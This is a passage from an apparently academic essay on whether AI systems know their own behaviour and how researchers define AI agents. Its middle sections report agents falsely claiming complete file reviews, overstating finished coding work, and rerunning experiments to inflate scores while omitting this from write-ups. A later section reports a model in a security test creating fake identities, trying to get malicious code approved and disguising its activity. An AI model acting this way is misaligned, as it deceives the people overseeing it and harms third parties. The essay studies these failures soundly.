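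Agents therefore have to rely on partial forecasts. A driver visiting a new city plans a route but not every turn of the wheel, and trusts herself to handle the rest. Löb's theorem makes even this trust hard to formalise. Demski and Garrabrant explain that an agent is inconsistent if its trust in its future self is based on trusting whatever its own reasoning will conclude. An agent that trusts its future self for no reason may put off a task forever, because it always expects to do the task later.

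### Does an agent have to be ignorant of its choice?

The arguments about size and forecasting show that complete self-knowledge is impossible. But they don't show that limited self-knowledge is part of what makes something an agent, because the limits on self-representation apply to thermostats and rocks too.

Levi's argument could support the further claim that an agent must be ignorant of what it will choose, if a choice requires more than one live option and being certain of the outcome removes the others. Liu and Price offer another argument, based on the idea that an agent takes responsibility for its answer and doesn't just predict it. At most, these arguments show that somebody who is still deliberating hasn't yet settled what she will do. This ignorance concerns only one question, lasts only until she decides, and is compatible with her knowing a great deal else about herself.

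An agent can deliberate only if it doesn't yet know what it will choose, but it can act without deliberating. A bacterium swims towards sugar without deliberating, and a being that always saw the best option at once could take it without wondering what to do. A diner who decided in the morning to order red wine knows what she will order before the waiter arrives, but ordering it is still something she does.

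## How well do AI systems know their own behaviour?

A system has special knowledge of itself only if it predicts or reports on itself better than an outsider with the same information could. A language model may correctly predict that it would refuse to help build a bomb, but anyone familiar with such models could have predicted the same, so the correct prediction doesn't show that the model has special knowledge of itself.

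### Predicting a single answer

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) based an experiment on this idea in *Looking Inward*. They trained Llama 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to answer questions about its own answers. For example, it had to give the second character of what it would write if asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct reply was "u". It had to reply without first writing out the completion. They also trained GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, on the same facts about Llama 70B.

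On question sets neither model had seen, Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama 70B's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better (49.4%) than Llama 70B did (36.6%). More training examples didn't close the gap. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model works out internally what it would write and then picks out the property it was asked about.

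In a second experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another company's model. Although this training included no new questions about itself, GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour partly followed the change, matching its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour only 21.7% of the time.

The ability was narrow. Before the special training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Even afterwards, they couldn't predict features of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama 70B's with 76.5%.

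Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, objected that GPT-4o may predict Llama 70B badly just because the two models are so different, and that a nearly identical model would be a better outsider to compare. They tested 21 open-weight models, some of which differed only in the random numbers their training started from. Each model compared pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. Song and colleagues measured its preference both from the probabilities it gave the two sentences and by asking it which was better.

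If a model could consult its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match the probabilities of a very similar model. Song and colleagues found no such advantage. How well one model's answers matched another's probabilities depended only on how similar the two models were. The result was the same when the models predicted words.

One of their measures of similarity makes special self-knowledge hard to detect. It defines the similarity of two models as the correlation between their probabilities. If a model's answers matched its own probabilities perfectly, their correlation with another model's probabilities would equal the similarity between the two models. Similarity would then fully explain the correlation, and no extra advantage from self-knowledge would show up. But in the models tested, a model's answers agreed with its own probabilities at only about 0.25,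 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

The two studies are compatible because Song and colleagues didn't train their models to predict their own behaviour. Such training can apparently give a model access to some simple properties of its next answer, but models seem to have little of this access without it.

### Predicting behaviour in general

The second letter of an answer matters much less than whether a model will lie under pressure. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested self-prediction on nine evaluations of behaviour, which covered lying, misuse of tools, demographic bias, breaking a company's policies and exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, among other things. Their twelve entries were six small and medium-sized models, and three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) that each ran both with and without extra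 reasoning. The method had four steps:

1. Measure how often a model behaves in a certain way under each of many conditions. In one evaluation, the conditions were academic subjects, and the rate was how often the model gave up a correct answer when the user objected.
2. Ask the model to predict its rate under each condition.
3. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual rates. A correlation of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the behaviour, and 0 means that they are unrelated to it.
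4. Ask the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", or put them to somebody else.

The table gives the average correlations with the behaviour of the model under test.

| Information given | The model, about itself | The model, about AI agents in general | Another model, about the model under test | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.10 |
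| The model's record under other conditions | 0.19 | – | 0.28 | – |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | – | 0.35 |

Self-reports based on a description were almost useless. Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, predicted that it would never give in to an objection in any subject. Showing models the exact items helped, but the question about AI agents in general worked just as well, since the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance. The best predictor was the average behaviour of the other models, which required no questions and had a correlation of 0.53 with the behaviour of the model under test.

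These results would mean little if all the models behaved alike, because there would be nothing special for each to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of a model's behaviour is its own:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average of the other models, and c is the highest correlation possible given the random error in the measurements. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.8, the share is 1 − (r/c)² = 1 − 0.75² = 0.44. The estimates ranged from about 0.04 for which academic subjects a model finds difficult to about 0.97 for which policies it breaks when working as an agent. So on some evaluations a model's behaviour differed substantially from the average of the others, and the models mostly failed to predict these differences.

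Another check compared how well a model's answers matched its own behaviour and that of other models. When models saw the exact test items, their answers had a correlation of 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models. Adding a model's answers to data on other models' behaviour slightly improved predictions of its own behaviour, mainly on demographic bias and on giving in to objections. But Blandfort and Pawar point out that a model could achieve this just by reading the test items well.

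Models did make consistently more favourable predictions when asked about themselves. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that had only a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. With the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On the evaluation of ability, they predicted higher scores for themselves, so they weren't just giving lower numbers whenever they were asked about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the main results, so it is less secure than the rest, but the direction of the difference is clear.

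The leading models were not clearly better than the smaller models at predicting themselves. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, their correlations were only 0.02 higher when they had a description and 0.04 higher when they had the items. The data can't rule out a modest improvement.

### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict the behaviour in the records, but the training changed how they behaved. Suppose a model gives in to 30% of objections and learns to say so. If the training also makes it give in less often, its answer of 30% will be too high. Retraining it on a new record might change its behaviour again.

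Training on one kind of self-prediction also didn't improve the other. Models that learned their rates under various conditions got better at stating such rates, but not at predicting from the exact items. Models that learned to predict single answers, as in Binder and colleagues' experiment, didn't get better at predicting their general tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this is because the computation that produces an answer already contains its second letter. Training can therefore teach a model to report that letter, but no single computation contains a rate across hundreds of situations.

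This explanation is plausible and makes the failure less surprising. A person knows how often she interrupts people only because she remembers doing it or because her friends complain. A language model normally has no memory of its other conversations. But lack of memory can't be the whole problem, since Claude Sonnet 4, working as an outside analyst, made better use of the models' records than the models did.

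### Noticing a planted concept

A system that knows little about its general tendencies could still know something about its present state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested this by inserting concepts into the internal activity of Anthropic's models. To find the pattern for "bread", he recorded a model's activity when it was asked to talk about bread, then subtracted its average activity for other words. He added this pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought.

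Lindsey set four requirements for introspective awareness. A model's report of its internal state has to be accurate, and it has to depend on that state, so that it would change if the state did. The model mustn't work out its state by reading its own output, and it has to register that it is in the state rather than just produce the word for it. For this reason, an answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before it mentioned the concept. Lindsey didn't show directly that any model met the fourth requirement.

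When the pattern was planted in the best place and at the best strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never claimed to notice anything. Planting concepts didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, so the patterns weren't just pushing it towards agreement. In one failed trial, where the planted concept was "ocean", it denied detecting any thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

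In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model normally called the word an accident, but if he also planted the concept of bread in its earlier internal activity, it accepted the word as intended. It had apparently checked the word against that earlier activity, not just reread the conversation. But the check could be fooled, much as people defended choosing a photograph they had actually rejected.

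Later studies suggest that noticing a planted concept and identifying it are separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that open-weight models often detected a planted concept without identifying it, and then guessed common words such as "apple". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how detection works in Google's Gemma3-27B. One group of internal features produces the answer "no" by default. A planted concept activates features earlier in the network, which suppress that group. These earlier features vary by concept but suppress much the same "no" features. Naming the concept depends on largely separate processes in later layers.

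This looks more like a way for a model to detect unusual activity than to read its own thoughts, but it does connect the model's report to its internal state. The ability also comes from training. Before Gemma3-27B had learned to act as an assistant, it reported a planted concept in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. OLMo-3.1-32B could tell the difference only after developers had trained it on pairs of better and worse answers.

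Models may detect more than they report. When the experimenters removed Gemma3-27B's learned tendency to refuse requests, its detection of planted concepts rose from 10.8% to 63.8% of trials, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model usually denied that anyone had planted a concept earlier in the conversation, although its internal activity showed signs of detection that faded only in the last layers. After it read a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, its sensitivity to planted concepts rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, and false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

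Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, planted a concept at one of ten places in a text and asked the model where it was. They identified some of the attention heads that help a model detect and locate the concept. Attention heads are the parts of a network that carry information from one place in the text to another. The heads they identified responded more strongly to concepts that the model located more accurately.

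### When can a model report what it has learned?

All these experiments put something artificial into a model. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) instead studied preferences that models had learned. The researchers trained models to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. One character, for example, chose between washing machines by weighing five features, such as noise and price. The models saw only which machine the character chose, not how much weight the character gave each feature. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the models for those weights.

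A model with 32 billion parameters learned to choose well long before it could explain its choices. Early in training, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the characters' true preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

Part of the change was in where the model stored the preferences. By the later stage, its choices depended on layers five or six places earlier in the network. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that reports become accurate once the preferences are stored early enough to be used by the parts of the network that put things into words. To test this, they trained a smaller model that normally gave poor reports, changing only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. It then reported its preferences much more accurately.

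They also compared the parts of the network that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for reporting. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, models that reported accurately averaged 0.34, while models that chose equally well but reported badly averaged 0.08. This is the best evidence so far that a model's report can come from the same source as its behaviour. But it comes from one artificial task, and the preferences belonged to characters the model was choosing for.

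### Reporting finished work

An agent should find it easier to know what it has just done than to predict its own tendencies, particularly if it runs on a language model, because the record of its actions is usually available to it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on twelve models to review collections of files, such as the code of a payments service or a set of mathematical proofs. They planted defects in the files and checked each agent's final report against the log of what it had opened. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. The table covers 1,140 runs.

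| What happened | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent read something from every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Agent left files unread and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Agent left files unread and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Agent left files unread and claimed a full review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

When agents left files unread, their reports were misleading about 80% of the time overall, and more than half the time for every model. All the files would have fitted into the models' working memory, so length didn't prevent the agents from reading them. Agents read more files when they had to share the work with other agents, but their reports on incomplete reviews were no more honest. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so ordinary work probably leads to fewer misleading reports.

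In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 work reports that coding agents gave programmers in real sessions. Of these reports, 37% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or didn't support. In a separate collection of claims that agents had withdrawn when users challenged them, 69% overstated how well the work had gone.

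In one session, a programmer asked an agent to repair a program that couldn't find the tables in its database. The agent added some code and reported that the tables would now be created before the program needed them. They weren't, because the new code skipped every instruction that began with a comment, and all of them did. The agent had made the change but hadn't checked that it worked, so it lacked the information to know that its report was wrong. An agent that claims to have read a file it never opened makes a different kind of error, because its report contradicts its own log.

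When AI agents misreport their own work, they mostly overstate their success. *AgentSWE* (2026) had AI agents build and improve other agents. In all nine final reports that the records didn't support, the agents claimed that the work was complete. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that its finished program produced the required output, although it had never run that version of the program. None of the 21 reports in which agents admitted failure or partial completion was found to be wrong.

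*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which two models' reasoning contradicted the impression their reports gave. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both repeated almost identical training runs so that luck would eventually make a useless method look good.

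Both models acknowledged in their reasoning that this would inflate their scores. Claude Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Both also presented their methods as more original than they were. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence, but the models plainly had information that they did not include in their write-ups.

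An outside checker with access to the log can often catch such errors. Yang and colleagues built one from GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the log. It scored 93% on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. The same model scored about 80% when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims.

### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that language models have no *self-model*, or internal representation of their own states and tendencies. This would explain why some self-reports had almost no correlation with behaviour, and why models failed to consult their probabilities about grammar. But it can't explain how a model can detect planted concepts without false alarms, or report preferences that nobody stated to it. If language models had no self-model, they would fail any definition of agency that requires self-knowledge. They could still monitor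 their work, since rerunning a failed test doesn't require any.

Blandfort and Pawar favour the explanation that models have a general picture of how AI assistants behave, learned from text about them. This explains why a question about AI agents in general works as well as a question about the model itself, and why one model's answers fit another's behaviour. It might also explain some false reports of finished work, because assistants normally report that the job is done. A prediction based on such a picture can be true and well founded, as when someone expects to panic in a fire because most people do. It would then meet a condition that required only true, warranted beliefs about oneself. But it isn't special self-knowledge, and it is unlike Anscombe's practical knowledge, which guides the action it concerns. These predictions are also currently too inaccurate to count as knowledge of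 most tendencies.

The remaining possibility is that models have a self-model but don't draw on it in their reports. The hidden signs of planted concepts support this, as do the preferences that became reportable once they moved to earlier layers. For general tendencies, the evidence is against it. Blandfort and Pawar let a model admit to bad behaviour as part of a total count, without singling it out, and this revealed nothing that direct questions had missed. So the general picture of assistants best explains what models say about their tendencies, though models do seem to have some knowledge of their present states that they don't report.

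False reports about unread files need a further explanation, because a system doesn't need a hidden self-model to read a log. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look successful, even when the work is incomplete. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, and responded by rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but their reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading 94% of the time. Smyth and colleagues didn't test whether training caused the false reports.

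A system may know things that its reports leave out, so a definition of agency that requires self-knowledge shouldn't rely on the reports. A dog can't report anything, and a person who lies about what she did may know that she did it. A better test is whether the information guides what the system does. When Claude Fable 5 repeated its training runs, it correctly identified in its reasoning what the repeats were for, and the runs that followed fitted that purpose. This is closer to practical knowledge than anything in its write-up.

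## How do definitions of AI agents compare, and do today's systems meet them?

Engineers' definitions of AI agents rarely mention self-knowledge. Most are about how much a program can do without someone directing each step.

### Is every program an agent?

In their 1995 textbook, Russell and Norvig required an agent only to perceive its environment and act on it. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, objected that their definition depends on what counts as an environment. If a program's environment is whatever supplies its input and receives its output, every program is an agent. Russell and Norvig might not have seen this as a problem, since they called the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems" and denied that it divides the world into agents and non-agents.

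Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that separates agents from ordinary programs. A payroll program fails theirs because the payments it calculates don't normally change what it reads next, and because it runs once and then stops until someone restarts it. A spell checker run on a finished letter fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects each word as the user types might pass. A thermostat passes, which Franklin and Graesser admit is strange. They require an agent to pursue its "own agenda", but allow that agenda to consist of goals a designer built in, so keeping a room at 19 degrees is enough.

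Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, distinguished a weak and a stronger notion of agency. On the weak notion, an agent has four properties:

- *Autonomy:* it works without direct intervention and partly controls what it does.
- *Social ability:* it communicates with people or other agents.
- *Reactivity:* it responds in good time to changes around it.
- *Pro-activeness:* it takes the initiative in pursuing goals.

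A thermostat has neither social ability nor initiative. A language-model agent that looks for the cause of a fault, responds to failed tests and asks a colleague for a missing password has all four properties.

On the stronger notion, builders also describe or construct the system in terms normally used for people, such as belief, intention and obligation. Wooldridge and Jennings defended this with Dennett's intentional stance, but used an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham to show that the stance needs a limit. We could coherently treat a light switch as a helpful agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to, but this is no more useful than attributing beliefs to Dennett's lectern. They concluded that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance. The description must include at least one attitude that carries information,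 such as belief, and at least one that guides action, such as desire, intention or commitment, so an agent could have desires but no commitments.

This criterion excludes light switches but too easily counts complicated software as an agent. Wooldridge and Jennings point out that even a complete technical description of a computer would be impractical for explaining why a menu appears when we click on an icon. That difficulty hardly makes the menu software an agent.

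### Current definitions

Wooldridge and Jennings warned that "agent" might become a "noise" term, and language models have made this more likely. *Agentic AI* (2026), an article from the French data protection authority (CNIL), says there is still no definition that everyone accepts. It cites the OECD's February 2026 report, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, as identifying around ten definitions.

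Companies tend to define agents by the technology they sell. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, quotes Anthropic's description of agents as "systems where LLMs [large language models] dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". This is a useful description of a product, but it would exclude every robot without a language model.

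Researchers have proposed broader definitions. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes AI agents as systems that can carry out increasingly complex, goal-directed action in several domains "with limited external control". Bent sets three minimum requirements, none of which a simple chatbot meets: an agent must make a measurable difference to its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep a representation of its surroundings from one interaction to the next.

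Bent applies these requirements somewhat inconsistently. Bent denies that expert systems, which answer questions from a fixed store of rules, are agents, partly because they can't learn. But learning is not one of the three requirements, and Bent counts an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner as an agent despite saying that it can't improve with experience.

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts agents with ordinary running programs: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". On this definition, an agent has a goal, a memory, an interface for observing and acting, and a generator that works out what to do while the agent runs. A language model by itself is not an agent because it has no memory and pursues no goal across interactions. A program that keeps a group of servers in a set condition is not an agent either, because it applies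 corrections its developers chose in advance.

Foster calls what the generator produces a "policy", meaning a course of action for the task at hand. Foster accepts that the trained model itself is a fixed function. A thermostat's rule is also a fixed function. The difference is that an engineer can list a thermostat's responses before installing it, whereas nobody can list in advance all the ways a language-model agent might try to repair a program.

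Official definitions are vaguer. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compared eleven official and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. It reports that the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, describes agentic AI in early guidance as a system that "integrates large language models with other tools" and can "plan, reason, take actions and learn". The European Union's AI Act doesn't mention agents but covers them under its definition of an AI system, which refers to "varying levels of autonomy" and "explicit or implicit objectives".

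Osmond and Jego criticise both. They object that the ICO attributes reasoning to a program that only predicts text, though their own definition also uses the word "planning". They also argue that autonomy is not a matter of level, because running in a loop is what makes a system an agent. On their view, a very advanced model that only writes text has no agency, while a smaller, older one that runs in a loop and can change a database has a lot. They are right that the loop matters more than the model's sophistication, but loops vary in length and permissions, so it still makes sense to speak of levels of autonomy.

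The table shows the minimum each definition requires. "Partly" means that the system must respond to the results of its actions but need not compare them with its goal.

| Definition | Goals | Internal structure | Persistence | Commitments | Self-monitoring | Goals of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Franklin and Graesser | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | No |
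| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, stronger | Yes | Optional | No | Optional | No | No |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Bent | Yes | A representation of its surroundings | Yes | No | No | No |
| Foster | Yes | Generator and memory | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| ICO | Implied | Language model and tools | No | No | Partly | No |
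| Barandiaran and colleagues (biological) | Norms | Processes that sustain one another | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |

### What builders took from philosophy, and what they left out

Nearly all the engineering definitions keep the idea that agents pursue goals. Wooldridge and Jennings took the intentional stance from Dennett, and the designers of belief-desire-intention programs took their idea of plans from Bratman. But none of the engineering definitions requires a system to have goals of its own.

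One reason is that the word "agent" has two meanings. Franklin and Graesser distinguish someone who acts from someone who acts in place of another with permission, as an estate agent does. Philosophers usually mean the first, but the buyer of an AI agent wants both. Foster therefore adds that an agent normally acts with authority from a *principal*, the person or organisation it works for. An agent may be able to delete a database without having the authority to do so. A philosopher may doubt that a system is an agent if its goal comes entirely from outside, whereas a customer would consider an agent defective if it replaced her goal with one of its own.

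Builders have also dropped the requirement that agents have minds. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that a robot can find its way around a room and do complicated things there without having beliefs like a person's. Someone deciding whether to let a program spend money needs to know what it will do unsupervised, and can learn much of this by testing it, without settling whether it really wants anything. Bent therefore uses the word "agenticness" instead of "agency", to leave the philosophical concept alone. That is sensible, but a system could meet Bent's definition without being an agent in the philosophical sense.

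Leaving out commitments is riskier, because it leaves the problems they solve unsolved. Foster lists several questions that existing software has no standard way to answer, such as when an agent has achieved its goal and when it should give up. Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal was an answer to both, though for much simpler systems. Foster also asks whether an agent's observations may change its goal, or only its beliefs about how to reach it. A language-model agent reads web pages and emails the same way it reads its instructions, so a stranger can plant text that redirects it. Anyone relying on the agent will certainly consider this a failure, even though it isn't a failure of agency under a definition without commitments.

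### Profiles instead of a threshold

Several researchers now rate systems on a number of scales instead of looking for a single line between agents and everything else. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that if regulators apply the same standards to every agent, they will put needless barriers in front of some and leave dangerous gaps in the oversight of others. They profile each system by its autonomy, its efficacy (how much it can affect its environment), the complexity of its goals, and the generality of its abilities.

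Dung uses five dimensions:

- *Goal-directedness* is minimal if attributing goals to the system helps to predict it, and high if the system chooses actions by working out the value of their outcomes.
- *Autonomy* is minimal if the system can start acting by itself, and high if it also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designers built in.
- *Efficacy* is lacking if a person has to carry out whatever the system suggests, low if the system acts under supervision or only in a virtual world, and high if it acts on the physical world without help.
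- *Planning* requires at least that the system has learned to do things because they will be useful later.
- *Intentionality* is the ability to act for reasons.

A system must be at least minimally goal-directed to be an agent, whatever its other abilities. A robot that chose every movement at random would affect the world without anyone's help, but it would not be pursuing a goal.

Dung's dimensions give roughly the following profiles for a robot vacuum cleaner and a language-model agent that repairs programs.

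| Dimension | Robot vacuum cleaner | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal: it keeps cleaning despite obstacles | At least minimal; there is only weak evidence that it compares outcomes internally |
| Autonomy | Minimal: it starts by itself but learns little beyond a map | None if it waits for a prompt; otherwise minimal or high, since it learned most of what it knows |
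| Efficacy | High: it removes dirt without help | Low: it changes things itself, but only in software |
| Planning | None: engineers programmed its return to the charger | At least minimal: training rewarded useful intermediate steps |
| Intentionality | None | Disputed |

On Dung's account, one system has more agency than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. The vacuum cleaner scores higher on efficacy and the language-model agent scores higher on planning, so neither has more agency overall. This result is odd, because the language-model agent can rewrite a bank's software while the vacuum cleaner cleans floors. It arises because Dung's highest level of efficacy requires acting on the physical world, even though the actions of people who work entirely on computers matter no less than other people's.

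Bent rates similar systems on scales that run from threshold through intermediate to advanced, and gets a different result. A personal assistant based on a language model is intermediate in interaction with its environment, complexity of goals, keeping track of things over time, and independence, but only reaches the threshold for learning. The vacuum cleaner matches it on independence and keeping track of things and scores lower on everything else, so the assistant is clearly more of an agent on these scales. Rating each feature separately gives more information than a yes or no, but the ranking still depends on which scales the researcher chose.

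*Agency in Humans and AI*, by Joyce Chai and Peter Railton, lists seven capacities:

1. representing the environment, oneself and the available options
2. having goals
3. working out the expected value of each option
4. choosing between options
5. planning and self-monitoring
6. learning when results differ from expectations
7. doing all this without outside control

Chai and Railton describe a vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room by moving around it, checks for dust now and then, and switches itself on or off accordingly. They see little reason to deny that it is an agent of a limited kind, like a sponge larva that swims towards the light and finds a place to settle on a reef. It has a simple version of most of the capacities, though it plans very little and learns little beyond the layout of the room.

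A language-model agent goes further on nearly all seven. It can represent a large program, compare several repairs and carry out a plan with many steps. Its self-monitoring is uneven, and it may rerun a failed test but then claim to have read files it never opened. It learns within a task by taking notes or rereading its own record, but its weights usually stay the same. Its independence is also limited because, as Chai and Railton point out, people still set the final goals of most AI agents, which can choose only subgoals and plans. Humans and other animals also form and change their final goals.

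### Do language models still wait for prompts?

Dung wrote in 2024 that ChatGPT starts acting only when someone gives it a prompt, and that language models cannot intervene in the world unless developers add something to them. Both statements are still true of a language model by itself, but no longer true of many systems that developers build around one.

Foster describes agents that run continuously and decide when to act. An agent monitoring a company's servers may notice a problem, rent extra computing power and reverse recent changes before anyone looks at the screen. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) recounts a more alarming case from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests new models for dangerous abilities. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's unreleased Mythos 5 looked up the maintainers of a piece of software, created several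 fake identities and tried to trick one of them into approving malicious code. When someone challenged it, the model altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

This system did more than produce text for a person to act on. Somebody still set its goal and started it, but the ability to start by oneself is a poor test of agency. Developers can add that ability with a timer that sends the model a message every hour. A lifeguard who stays in her chair until someone shouts for help is also waiting for a prompt, and she is still an agent.

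Efficacy is a better guide to how much harm a system could do than to what kind of system it is. If an administrator removes a program's access to email, the program can do less, but nothing inside it has changed. Dung accepts a similar consequence for people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes. On his account, they are agents but have less agency than before. It seems more natural to say they have lost most of their means of acting.

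### Four verdicts

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, conclude that language models are not agents. They apply the three conditions from 2009, which Barandiaran helped to write:

- *Individuality.* A language model doesn't produce or maintain itself, and once its training is over, nothing it writes leaves any trace in it.
- *Norms of its own.* Its developers chose what counted as an error during training. Nothing is at stake for the model, and it doesn't notice its mistakes unless someone asks about them.
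- *Being the source of its activity.* The prompt sets it going, and it then runs on like a ball down a slope. But each word it writes becomes part of its next input. With memory, plans and tools, the model can partly reshape the slope.

They compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to know what he is doing. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks" and say it can carry out tasks whose purposes come from people.

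The remark about mistakes is out of date for language-model agents, which often run a test, find that it fails and try something else without being told to. This doesn't affect the main argument, because someone else still decided that the test should pass. But Barandiaran and Almendros also accept self-sustaining habits as a basis for agency, and the models that continued an inherited run of unsuitable trades showed something slightly similar, since each new trade extended the record that had encouraged it. This habit is very weak and lasts only as long as the record. Still, it suggests that the verdict depends on how developers set up a particular system and may not apply to every system that contains a language model.

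The philosopher Luciano Floridi reaches the opposite conclusion. According to Fourie, Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed in 2004 that an agent interacts with its environment, can change its own state without an outside trigger, and can change the rules by which its state changes. Floridi describes systems like ChatGPT as having agency without intelligence. Barandiaran and Almendros reply that this is too liberal, because not everything a system outputs is an action. The 2004 criteria do leave out purpose, which distinguishes reaching for a bicycle from being blown into it by the wind.

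Interpretationists, including the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, follow Dennett in tying beliefs and desires to how well they explain behaviour. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, similarly holds that an AI system has agency to the extent that it is useful to describe it in terms of beliefs and goals. He treats this as essentially equivalent to the system adapting robustly, in a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. But the two standards are not always equivalent. Attributing goals to a chess program is very useful, even though the program can adapt to nothing except chess. A language-model agent can adapt to a wider range of environments than the chess program, but it may not pursue goals more coherently, since irrelevant details of a prompt can change what a language model does.

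Ward regards agency as only one of the conditions for being a *person*. The others are understanding other minds and self-awareness, which he divides into knowing facts about oneself, knowing that they apply to oneself, introspection, and the ability to reflect on one's goals and change them. His example of the second part is an AI system that knows systems of a certain kind should send their users regular updates, but may never send any if it doesn't realise it is one of them. Ward found the evidence mixed and knew of no tests of the last ability. Later experiments on how well models predict their own behaviour weaken the case for self-awareness. They count against calling these systems persons, but not against calling them agents, since an agent, such as a squirrel, need not be a person.

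In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle reject the question behind these verdicts. They argue that agency is a status that people give one another, not a property that a model could have more or less of. Following the anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman, they divide agency into two parts. *Flexibility* means that people control their behaviour, design it to achieve something, and anticipate how others will react. *Accountability* means that others can praise or blame them for that behaviour, and that they have rights and duties to act. Of the six definitions from the 1990s that Timaite and Castelle examined, only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any accountability.

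Timaite and Castelle suggest asking whether a user would blame an AI agent for a failure, or expect it to return a gift. If these questions sound absurd, they think, it isn't yet an agent. They also warn that companies have a motive to call their products agents, since this makes it easier to blame the product when something goes wrong. That is a good reason to be careful with the word, but it doesn't show that agency is only a status. A cat stalks a bird whether or not anyone holds it responsible, and a program with access to a database can delete it whatever people think of the program. Even on Timaite and Castelle's own account, flexibility depends largely on what the system itself can do.

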